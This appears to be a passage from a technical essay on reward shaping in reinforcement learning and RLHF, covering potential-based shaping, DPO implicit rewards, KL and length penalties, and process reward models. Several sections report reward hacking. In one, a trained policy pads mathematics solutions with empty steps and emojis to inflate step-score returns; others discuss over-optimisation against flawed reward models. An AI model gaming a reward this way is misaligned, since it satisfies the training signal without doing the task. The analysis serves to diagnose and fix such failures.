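| Down | −5 | +0.603 | −4.397 | +0.225 |

Moving up gives an immediate reward of 4 and moving down gives −5, but the upper cell's lower value cancels the difference, so moving down keeps its advantage of +0.225.

### When the invariance fails

The proof needs the shaping term and the training algorithm to use the same discount factor. If the shaping uses $\gamma_s$ and the training uses $\gamma$, the added reward is

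$$\gamma_s\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \left( \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) \right) + (\gamma_s - \gamma)\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets is harmless. The remainder is an ordinary reward for reaching states with high potential.

In the earlier two-action example, ending the episode gives a reward of 1, and continuing leads to an endless state worth 0.9 at the time of the decision. If the endless state has a potential of 0.2 and every other state has a potential of 0, shaping with the matching discount of 0.9 adds 0.18 to the reward for continuing and subtracts 0.02 on every later step. The later subtractions total 0.18 when discounted to the time of the decision, so they cancel the bonus. If the designer instead adds the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, continuing earns a bonus of 0.2 with no later subtractions. Its value rises to 1.1, and the two advantages swap signs.

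The proof also requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are $100 + 10\gamma$ and $1000\gamma$, so the second state has the higher shaped reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.101. Setting the final potentials to zero fixes this, but setting only the last shaping reward to zero doesn't, because the potentials one step earlier can cause the same problem.

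The same requirement explains why adding a constant to every reward can change behaviour. A constant $c$ per step equals the shaping term for a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ except on the final step, where the shaping term would be $c/(1-\gamma)$ and the constant is only $c$. In the two-action example, adding 0.03 to every reward made continuing look better than ending by 0.17. Adding 0.3 instead of 0.03 to the reward for ending would restore the correct difference of 0.1 in favour of ending.

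Grześ's rule also applies to episodes that stop at a time limit, because they count as ending there. An exception is when the algorithm adds the critic's estimate for the state where the episode was cut. If that critic has learned the shaped values, its estimate already contains $-\Phi$, so the potential at that state should be kept rather than set to zero.

Both the form of the potential and its final value are easy to get wrong. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model to propose subgoals and score an agent's progress towards each one. They use the score as a potential and conclude that bad scores can't change the optimal policy. But their shaping term, $\gamma\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g)$, uses the same subgoal $g$ for both states. When the subgoal changes to $g'$, the next term subtracts $\Phi(s',g')$, so the potentials no longer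 cancel. If the finished subgoal scores 1 and the next one scores 0.2, the agent keeps a bonus of 0.72 at $\gamma = 0.9$, even if the subgoal was useless. Using $\Phi(s',g')$ for the next state would fix this.

Their numerical check also leaves the final potential above zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a best shaped value of 0.71 for a problem whose unshaped value is 0.9. If the final potential were zero, shaping would subtract 1 and give −0.1. The optimal policy stayed the same in all four of their tests, but this isn't guaranteed without the condition that the final potential is zero.

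### What shaping does to a GAE estimate

The invariance concerns exact advantages. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to every residual, and if the critic stays as it was, the GAE estimate changes by

$$-\Phi(s_t) + \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \Phi(s_{t+l+1}).$$

This is the earlier formula for a critic with error $u$, where $u$ is now $\Phi$. Shaping lowers the correct value of every state by $\Phi$, so the old critic now overestimates it by that amount.

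As before, the first term is only a baseline, so it can make the gradient noisier but doesn't bias it. The sum does bias the gradient unless $\lambda = 1$.

In the column with the backwards potential, suppose the critic was exact before the shaping began. The upper cell's potential is 10 higher than the lower cell's, so the sum favours moving up by $9(1-\lambda)$, while the true advantages favour moving down by 0.45. At $\lambda = 1$ the average estimates still favour moving down by 0.45. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a common default, the bias exactly cancels the true difference. At $\lambda = 0$ they favour moving up by 8.55.

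Subtracting $\Phi$ from the critic removes the bias immediately, because every residual returns to its old value. A critic trained on the shaped rewards will eventually learn the same correction, to the extent that it can represent that correction. The risk of bias is greatest when a developer introduces a potential, or changes it substantially, partway through a run.

Potential-based shaping leaves the advantage estimates unchanged in methods that sum each answer's token rewards and compare the totals within a group of answers to the same prompt. With $\gamma = 1$ and zero potential at the end, shaping subtracts the prompt's potential $\Phi$ from every total, and subtracting the group average cancels this shift.

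Schulman and colleagues also interpret GAE as shaping. If the potential is the critic's prediction, the shaped reward is the residual $\delta_t$. GAE sums these residuals with a discount of $\gamma\lambda$, whereas the shaping used $\gamma$, so its bias at $\lambda < 1$ is another case of mismatched discounts.

### Why shaping can still speed up learning

If shaping never changes an exact advantage, it can help only by changing the estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows how this works for Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects them after each step. It compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its estimates. Given the same experience, both make identical corrections. Their estimates therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which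 is the same for all actions in a state, so any rule that chooses actions using only the differences between their estimates gives both learners the same behaviour.

A potential is therefore a set of initial guesses, and it can work badly with the learner's own. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows this with the best potential available, the optimal value function $V^*$. With it, every optimal action earns a shaped reward of 0 and every other action earns less. Yet on a 25-by-25 grid, learners whose action values started at −1 or +1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. A learner that started at 0 converged quickly, though its behaviour took longer to settle.

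Their remedy is to add $-b/(1-\gamma)$ to the potential of every non-final state, which raises the reward on every step before the last by $b$. They choose

$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}} - r_{\text{step}},$$

where $Q_{\text{init}}$ is the starting estimate and $r_{\text{step}}$ is the usual reward per step. On any step before the last, the first correction to an estimate is then proportional to $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for the original potential, whatever the starting estimate and the reward per step. Its sign doesn't always match the direction in which the potential moved. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a rise from 10 to 10.05 still gives a shaping reward of about −0.05, because discounting outweighs the small gain.

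The drawback appears at the last step, because the final potential has to stay at zero. If each step has a reward of $-1$, the estimates start at 0 and $\gamma = 0.99$, then $b = 1$ and entering any final state adds a bonus of 100. The exact advantages are unchanged, since every trajectory receives the same total bonus. Early in training, however, the learner may head straight for any final state it has found, including a bad one.

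### Preserving the best policy is a weaker guarantee

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider class of bonuses that keep the optimal policies. These bonuses only have to keep the best actions equally good and every other action worse. The paper's method, ADOPS, estimates the returns from the task reward and from the bonus separately, and adjusts the bonus only where it would change which actions are best. Because ADOPS uses estimates of values in the particular environment, it is consistent with the converse proved by Ng and colleagues.

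The extra freedom seems useful in practice. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, Forbes and colleagues found that ADOPS outperformed the raw novelty bonus, while earlier optimality-preserving conversions of that bonus did not. The guarantee holds for exact value functions, but the algorithm uses its critics' estimates.

ADOPS bonuses can also change the advantages of a policy that isn't optimal yet. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a bonus changes them to 1, 0 and 0.5, leaving the best action the same. If the policy currently chooses these actions with probabilities 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, the covariance between the true and changed rewards is −0.05. A small exponential update on the changed rewards therefore lowers the true return at first, although continued training would eventually reach the best action.

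### A learned model as a potential

Using an unreliable preference model as a potential keeps its errors out of the advantage. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show a small vision-language model pairs of images from a simulated robot task and ask which image is closer to the goal. They fit a preference model to the answers, squash its output to between 0 and 0.9, and use the result as a potential, which they set to 0 in final states. The reward for completing the task is 1. An earlier method used such a preference model as the reward, so a wrong label could change the task.

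A bad label then gives the learner a worse hint but does not change the exact advantages. The method retrains the potential during learning and recomputes the shaped rewards of stored experience each time, so old and new data stay consistent. In two sets of simulated robot tasks, it sped up learning even with imperfect labels from small models.

This protection requires a reliable reward to which the shaping term can be added. A robot simulator can check whether a drawer is open, and a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. For an answer's helpfulness or tact, the learned model is the only reward, so using it as a potential would leave nothing to optimise.

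### Learned rewards that turn out to be advantages

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a discriminator to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, while the learner tries to make them indistinguishable. The discriminator's estimate that an action came from the expert is

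$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $f$ is the learned function. Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator can do no better than one half everywhere. Then $e^{f}$ must equal the expert's action probability. For an expert that is optimal under a reward plus an entropy bonus, the logarithm of that probability is the optimal advantage, so $f = A^*$.

$A^*$ works as a reward in the same environment because it equals the true reward after shaping with $V^*$. But the shaping depends on where each action leads, and that can change. In the column of cells, without the entropy bonus, the optimal advantage of moving down is 0 everywhere, while that of moving up is −0.171 from the centre and −0.19 from the lower cell. If someone swaps the controls so that pressing "down" moves the system up, the learned reward still favours pressing "down", which now leads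 to the top end and a true return of 0. Pressing "up" twice would have earned 0.9.

Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL, separates the reward from the shaping by writing the learned function as

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, then under a condition on how its states connect, $g$ recovers the true reward and $h$ recovers $V^*$, each up to a constant. There is also a proof that a learned reward must depend only on the state to give the right policy under all possible dynamics.

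Their experiments are consistent with this. In random problems with 16 states, a reward that could depend on the action became a shaped advantage, and policies trained on it after the dynamics changed were only slightly better than random. The state-only reward transferred perfectly. In a harder test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Training with the state-only reward gave an average score of 130.3, compared with 315.5 for training with the true reward and −58.8 for reusing a policy that had imitated the expert.

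Restricting the reward to states also lowered performance when nothing changed between training and testing. On an imitation task with a running robot, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version 1,839.8. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how the policy optimiser and the environment affect whether a transferable reward can be recovered.

### Preferences that reflect regret

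Preference data can produce the same substitution. The usual model assumes that people compare two stretches of behaviour by the reward earned in each. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) considers instead that people compare them by regret, which is how far each stretch falls short of the best possible behaviour. Regret equals minus the sum of the optimal advantages in the stretch.

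Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until an agent reaches a goal. One agent takes two steps towards the goal and another takes two steps away. Both get a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split of preferences. Their regrets are 0 and 4, and most people would surely prefer the agent that got closer. An earlier study by Knox's group found that regret also fitted a set of human preferences better than the usual model did.

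If people judge by regret and the developer fits the usual model, the fitted function is $A^*$, not $r$. With perfect data, using it as a reward does no harm, because $A^*$ is the true reward shaped with $V^*$. By the proof above, every policy keeps its true advantages as long as training uses the same discount factor. Even with a different discount factor, the optimal policies stay optimal, because the best reward available in every state is 0 and there is never a reason to accept less reward now for more later.

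Real data leave a constant in the scores undetermined. If all the compared stretches have the same length, adding $c$ to every step's score doesn't change the predicted preferences. In the example with a reward of −1 per step, stepping away from the goal and back has a total advantage of −2. With $c = 1.5$ this loop scores +1, so an agent that treats the scores as rewards would repeat the loop forever. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action in each state isn't affected.

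Knox and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with preferences generated from regret. Over 1,080 training runs, the sign of the best loop's total was highly predictive of which of the two ways of using the scores worked better. Adding comparisons that included steps after the end of an episode, where the reward is zero by definition, moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. They warn that a bias for or against ending an episode often remains.

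The choice between the two assumptions doesn't matter for language models that give one answer to one prompt, because two stretches that start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance differ in regret by as much as they differ in return. The choice matters in conversations with several turns, where a person may judge a reply partly by how well the conversation could go from there.

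### DPO's implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on preference pairs directly. Its implicit reward for a token is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that for the policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal under a token reward $r$ with a KL penalty,

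$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

Here $V^*$ includes future penalties. The right-hand side is $r$ plus a shaping term with $\gamma = 1$, so the implicit reward is an optimal advantage.

Suppose a three-token answer gets a score of 3 at the end, and $V^*$ is 2.2 at the prompt, 2.6 after one token and 1.9 after two. The implicit rewards are +0.4, −0.7 and +1.1. They add up to 0.8, which is the final score minus the prompt's value. Every answer to the same prompt has the same 2.2 subtracted, so comparisons between answers don't change. This is why DPO can learn from scores for whole answers and still assign credit to individual tokens.

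The equation holds for whatever reward the preferences imply, even if that reward is wrong. If annotators favour flattering answers, the implicit reward is an accurate advantage for a reward that favours flattery. Rafailov and colleagues make the related point that the training data determine how close the learned advantage is to the true one.

Their evidence that trained models assign credit sensibly is qualitative. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then changed the salary and job level in a correct summary. The implicit rewards changed most at the altered tokens and little at most others. A second experiment suggests that the implicit reward is exploitable. Searching for answers with higher probability under the DPO model, keeping the five best partial answers at each step, raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five made the answers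 much longer and lowered the win rate, which they interpret as a sign of over-optimisation.

### What preferences can identify

For a single prompt and $\gamma = 1$, the part of a token-level reward that preferences can't determine is exactly the part that doesn't affect advantages. Suppose two token rewards give every finished answer the same total, apart from a constant for the prompt, and let $d$ be the difference between them. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial answer, so the sum of $d$ over that sequence is a function of the state. Shifting this function by a constant so that it is zero for finished answers gives a potential $\Phi$ with $d = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. The two rewards therefore differ only by shaping, and every policy has the same advantages under both.

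This argument assumes unlimited comparisons that cover every answer and annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Other kinds of data leave other things open:

| Data | What stays undetermined | Effect on the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Finished answers to one prompt, Bradley–Terry noise | Constant per prompt, split of credit between tokens | None |
| Stretches of equal length | Constant per step | None if episodes have a fixed length; otherwise favours longer or shorter ones |
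| Finished answers, perfectly consistent labels | Everything except the order | Can change sizes and signs |
| Demonstrations by an optimal expert | At least the potential | None, until the dynamics change |

Under Bradley–Terry, the share of people who prefer one answer shows how much better it is, so if everyone always agrees, the labels show only the order. Suppose answers A, B and C always rank in that order, and the policy picks each a third of the time. Scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit the labels and give B an advantage of +0.27, but scores of 1, 0.1 and 0 fit equally well and give B an advantage of −0.27. Even with noisy labels, the size of the differences depends on the assumed link between scores and choices. A different link would stretch some differences more than others.

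Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. They catalogue which changes to the reward leave each kind of data the same, and which leave the result of each use of the reward the same. A data source is good enough for a given use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result of that use the same. Comparisons of finished answers meet this condition for computing advantages on the same prompts, but demonstrations don't meet it for training in a new environment.

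### Measuring the distance between rewards

Mean squared error is a poor way to compare rewards because it counts shaping as error. In the column of cells, shaping with the backwards potential changes the six possible rewards by up to 10 and gives a mean squared error of about 32, but it leaves every advantage unchanged. In the two-action example, an error of 0.03 in one state reverses both advantages, even though the mean squared error is below 0.001.

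Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) in 2020 that removes the shaping first. It replaces each reward with

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[ \gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S') \right],$$

where the states $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the action $A$ comes from another. Substituting $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for $r$ gives exactly zero, so two rewards that differ by shaping have the same $C$. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two results over a chosen set of transitions and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for rewards that agree up to shaping and positive scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

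The random draws may pair a state and action with a next state that cannot follow them in practice. A learned reward has no training data on such transitions, so its scores there may be arbitrary, but they still affect the distance.

STARC (standardised reward comparison), which Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a family of distances that can use the environment's real transitions. One version replaces each reward with

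$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi_r(s') \right] - V^\pi_r(s)$$

for some fixed policy $\pi$, which is simply the advantage $A^\pi_r(s,a)$. It then scales both advantage functions to the same size and measures how far apart they are. In the two-action example, the true advantages of +0.05 and −0.05 and the surrogate advantages of −0.085 and +0.085 become exact opposites after scaling, so the distance is as large as it can be. Skalse and colleagues proved that STARC distances bound the worst-case loss in true return from both sides. Computing them requires the true reward or a stand-in for it, so for language models they can compare a surrogate with a gold model but not with what people actually want.

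EPIC and this version of STARC give different results for the advantage-like rewards that AIRL can produce. In the environment where the expert acted, the STARC distance between $r(s,a)$ and $A^*(s,a)$ is zero, since every policy has the same advantages under both. The EPIC distance is generally positive, because $A^*(s,a)$ depends on where each action originally led and doesn't change when EPIC's formula pairs the action with a different next state. Zero is more useful for training in the same environment. But if the dynamics may change, as for a robot that may lose the use of two legs, the positive distance is a useful warning, and STARC would have to be recomputed with the new dynamics to provide it.

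## Added reward terms that change the advantage

Most terms that developers add to a learned reward are not potential-based, and they change the advantage. Some keep the policy near its starting point, some keep its answers short, and others give feedback before an answer is finished. If a developer adds a term $f$, training maximises $r̂ + f$, whose error is $e + f$. Advantages are linear in the reward, so the term adds its own advantage, $A^\pi_f(s,a)$, to the gap.

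When the whole answer is one action, the mean squared gap under the current policy is the variance of $e+f$. The term makes this smaller only if

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(e, f) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(f).$$

An added term unrelated to the reward error therefore widens the gap between surrogate and true advantage on average. It may still be useful, since some errors speed up learning.

### The KL penalty as a reward

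PPO implementations usually put the KL penalty inside the reward. In the form that Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, every token has a reward of $-\beta$ times its log-probability ratio, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Over a whole answer the penalties add up to $-\beta \log \left( \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \right)$. The average of this over the policy's answers is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence, so the penalty contributes

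$$A^\pi_{\text{KL}}(x,y) = -\beta\left( \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \mathrm{KL}\left( \pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \right) \right)$$

to the advantage. Unlike an ordinary reward, the penalty depends on the policy. Differentiating it adds a term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$ to the gradient, but that average is zero, so an algorithm can treat the log ratio as a fixed reward during each update.

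The optimum of the penalised objective is $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r̂(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r̂(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log Z(x).$$

The right-hand side is the same for every answer to the prompt, so every regularised advantage is zero. In the earlier example, where the reward model overrates the worst of four answers, $\beta = 1$ gives:

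| Answer | Probability | Advantage from $r̂$ | Advantage from KL | Sum | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.292 | +0.117 | −0.117 | 0 | +0.535 |
| B | 0.239 | −0.083 | +0.083 | 0 | +0.135 |
| C | 0.145 | −0.583 | +0.583 | 0 | −0.265 |
| D | 0.323 | +0.217 | −0.217 | 0 | −0.465 |

Training has stopped with D, the worst answer, more likely than it was at the start. The penalty counts against both D and A, the best answer. This narrows D's gap from +0.68 to +0.47 but widens A's from −0.42 to −0.54. The penalty depends only on how far an answer's probability has moved, not on whether the move was justified.

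This comparison leaves the KL penalty out of the true objective. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) includes it in both objectives, which makes sense if staying near the reference policy is part of the goal. The exact penalty then cancels from the difference between the objectives, leaving only the reward error. At the optimum above, the regularised true advantage is the negative of the original gap, which is −0.68 for D.

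The cancellation holds only with the exact penalty, but developers often clip the log ratio to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ because rare answers with extreme ratios make training unstable. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the current policy as under the reference policy has a log ratio of 6.9. With $\tau = 5$, the penalty uses 5 instead and doesn't grow if the answer becomes even more likely. Tang and colleagues show that a lower $\tau$ reduces sampling noise but adds a mismatch that extra samples don't remove.

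The penalty also favours short answers. At each token the log ratio averages to a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so each further token adds to the penalty on average. With $\beta = 0.05$ and an average divergence of 0.02 per token, 500 more tokens add 0.5. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) notes that this could stop a model from learning long chains of reasoning, and offsets it with a bonus for length. In its experiments the bonus consistently led to longer answers and better reasoning.

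### Length penalties

Reward models often overrate long answers, and the usual remedy is to subtract a fixed amount per token. Suppose the reward error is $bL(y)$, where $L$ is the answer's length, and the developer subtracts $cL(y)$. The gap becomes

$$(b - c)\left( L(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[L(y')] \right).$$

The gap between surrogate and true advantage is zero when the length penalty $c$ equals the reward model's length bias $b$. The gap is smaller than it would be without the penalty when $0 < c < 2b$, and larger when $c > 2b$. For example, if the reward model overrates answers by 0.2 per 100 tokens and the average answer has 400 tokens, a 600-token answer has a gap of +0.4. A penalty of 0.2 per 100 tokens removes this gap, while a penalty of 0.5 per 100 tokens changes it to −0.6.

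A single length penalty rarely fits every prompt. If the reward model's bias toward longer answers is 0.2 on casual questions and zero on mathematical proofs, a penalty of 0.2 corrects the bias on casual questions but creates an error of 0.2 on proofs. A penalty of 0.1 leaves an error of 0.1 on both. The bias is also hard to estimate because longer answers are sometimes better. A correlation between length and score therefore reflects both the bias and a real preference for detail, and only measuring the true reward can separate them.

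### Bounded and sigmoid scores

Fu, Zhao and colleagues tested a different kind of change, which transforms the score instead of adding to it. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each answer with $M$ answers from the reference policy:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\left( r̂(x,y) - r̂(x,y_{\text{ref}}^m) \right).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the average probability, computed from the reward model, that the new answer is preferred. It lies between 0 and 1, and because it rises with $r̂$, the ranking of answers to a prompt stays the same.

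PAR can change the ranking of policies because a policy's return is an average. Suppose one policy always scores 1 point above a single reference answer, and another scores 4 points above it half the time and 1 point below it otherwise. The second policy has the higher average raw score (1.5 points above the reference, compared with 1), but the first, more consistent policy has the higher average PAR reward (0.73, compared with 0.63).

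Whether PAR narrows the gap depends on whether high scores are deserved. In the earlier group with true rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the reward model gave the worst answer a score of 3. With one reference answer scored at 0.5, PAR cuts the worst answer's advantage from +1.8 to +0.30. Much of that drop is only a change of scale, because the sigmoid's slope at its centre is 1/4 and multiplying by 1/4 would already reduce the advantage to +0.45. The three better answers still have negative advantages. If high scores are deserved, the transform hides real differences. Answers scoring 3 and 5 above the reference differ by 0.04 after the transform, about a twelfth of the difference the central slope would give.

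The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. A language-model judge then compared the results with the supervised fine-tuned model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, with a correction for length:

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
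| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
| Log of a centred sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The improvement may come more from keeping the reward small than from the sigmoid's shape. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum did almost as well as PAR, even though it is linear and multiplies every advantage by the same factor while those two numbers stay fixed. Both methods keep the reward small, which makes the critic's task easier and the KL penalty relatively stronger. In separate runs, a larger KL coefficient also lowered the surrogate reward and raised the win rate. PAR's benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic and cancels any linear rescaling when it divides by the standard deviation.

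PAR probably delays over-optimisation more than it prevents it. With a bounded reward, the penalised optimum can't make any answer more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. The experiments used $\beta = 0.005$, which gives a limit of $e^{200}$. The exact optimum would put nearly all its probability on answers near the top of the surrogate ranking, including overrated ones. Fu, Zhao and colleagues similarly report that PAR has little effect on the best checkpoint of a run, and they see its main benefit as a longer period in which it is safe to stop training. That benefit was less evident on Qwen3-4B-Base, where training on raw scores didn't collapse.

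### Scoring every step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which gives more frequent feedback than one score at the end. The simplest scheme adds $p_k$, the score after step $k$ of $K$, to the reward for that step, so the return from step $k$ includes all the scores that follow. Any harmless extra step then raises the return.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO. The reward was 5 points for a correct answer plus the sum of the step scores, each at most 1, so six empty steps scoring 0.9 each added more reward than a correct answer. The policy learned to write many short steps, some with a single word or an emoji, and one such solution had a return of 146.

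They tried two repairs. Clipping replaces each score with $\min(p_k - \eta, 0)$ for a threshold $\eta$, so good steps earn nothing and doubtful ones cost something. The "delta" method uses $p_k - p_{k+1}$, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last gets none. From step $k$ onwards these differences add up to $p_k$, however many steps follow. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark was:

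| Reward | Most likely answer | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correctness only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With summed step scores (after one epoch) | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With clipping | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With clipping and delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The delta method resembles potential-based shaping, but its reward at step $k$ subtracts the score of a step that the policy hasn't written yet. Policy-gradient methods ignore rewards earlier than the action they are updating, so the subtraction doesn't affect step $k+1$, which is still credited with its own score. The last step gets no such credit, which creates an incentive to continue rather than finish. Clipping the scores first removes this incentive for good steps, because they then score 0. Across six models, combining clipping with the delta method changed accuracy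 on the most likely answer by between −0.42 and +0.86 percentage points compared with rewarding correctness alone, and mostly repaired the harm that the step scores had caused.

A per-step penalty was less reliable. Gao, Xu and colleagues tested it on artificially padded solutions and found that the padded version could still have the higher return. This happens whenever a useless step scores more than the penalty.

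Averaging the step scores doesn't remove the incentive either. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method whose reward is

$$\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k + (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{correct}},$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If a solution has two difficult steps scoring 0.5, adding eight trivial ones at 0.95 raises its average to 0.86. *ScalePRM* (2025) gave the average a weight of 40% and the verdict on the answer 60%, and the number of steps climbed steadily during training. Another scheme in the same work had the opposite fault: without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions shrank to a single step.

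In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) use the lowest step score instead of the sum, since extra steps can't raise a minimum. They multiply each score $p_k$ by a weight proportional to $e^{-p_k/T}$, with the weights summing to one. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. All steps up to that one share its low return, and later steps get zero.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, summing the scores made training collapse at the start, while using the minimum performed as well as rewards from checked answers with about 30% of the training steps. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems produced their best model, which averaged 53.3% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. But the minimum can only stay the same or fall as a solution gets longer, so it favours short solutions. They observed some solutions with one step or none,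 and others that planned an approach without carrying it out.

### Differences between step scores

A more direct way to stop rewarding extra steps is to make each step's reward the increase in score, $p_k - p_{k-1}$. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, leaving the finished answer's score minus the prompt's. If the developer sets the finished answer's score to zero, this is potential-based shaping and doesn't affect the advantage. Otherwise the term amounts to a second outcome reward, with its own errors.

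Unequal final potentials can reverse a ranking, as in Grześ's example with two final states. Two recent papers keep the final potential and still claim that the optimal policy can't change. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the shaping terms add up to the bonus for the finished answer. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) trains a small network to produce the potential and gives its output a weight of 0.3.

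The reported gains also count against the claim that the learned term preserves the advantages. Chu reports that the term raised GRPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 84.3% to 90.8%. A term that preserved the advantages would cancel out of GRPO's group comparisons, so if the gain is real, it came from changing the objective.

*TACO* (2026) makes a more careful claim about a similar term, which is based on whether a model can answer correctly before and after using a tool. It cites the invariance theorem to support the form of the reward, but doesn't claim a guarantee for the whole training procedure, which normalises scores within groups.

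Later adjustments can also undo the cancellation. *SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards coding agents for increases in a potential that tracks repaired tests and relevant files found. Before clipping, an agent that breaks a feature and then repairs it loses and regains the same amount, but the method clips gains and losses in test results at different levels. If a method capped losses at 0.2 and gains at 0.5, an agent would gain 0.3 each time it broke and repaired tests worth 0.5. With the caps swapped, it would lose 0.3 each time.

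### Bonuses added to the advantage

A developer can also add a step bonus $f_t$ directly to the advantage, which credits step $t$ with only $f_t$. Adding the bonus to the reward instead credits step $t$ with that bonus and all later ones, $\sum_{i \ge t} f_i$. Suppose $f_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ and the final potential is zero. This bonus does not affect the expected gradient when added to the reward, but when added to the advantage it favours every step that raises $\Phi$, and the invariance theorem no longer applies.

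Researchers often choose this second option for agents that take many steps. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) concluded from its ablations that combining the signals at the advantage level was crucial. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) adds the judgement of a general-purpose model not trained for the task.

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, use such a bonus to discourage long reasoning. Their potential is the success rate when the model has to answer almost immediately, within 16 tokens. The bonus for a segment of reasoning is

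$$\gamma_k\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k),$$

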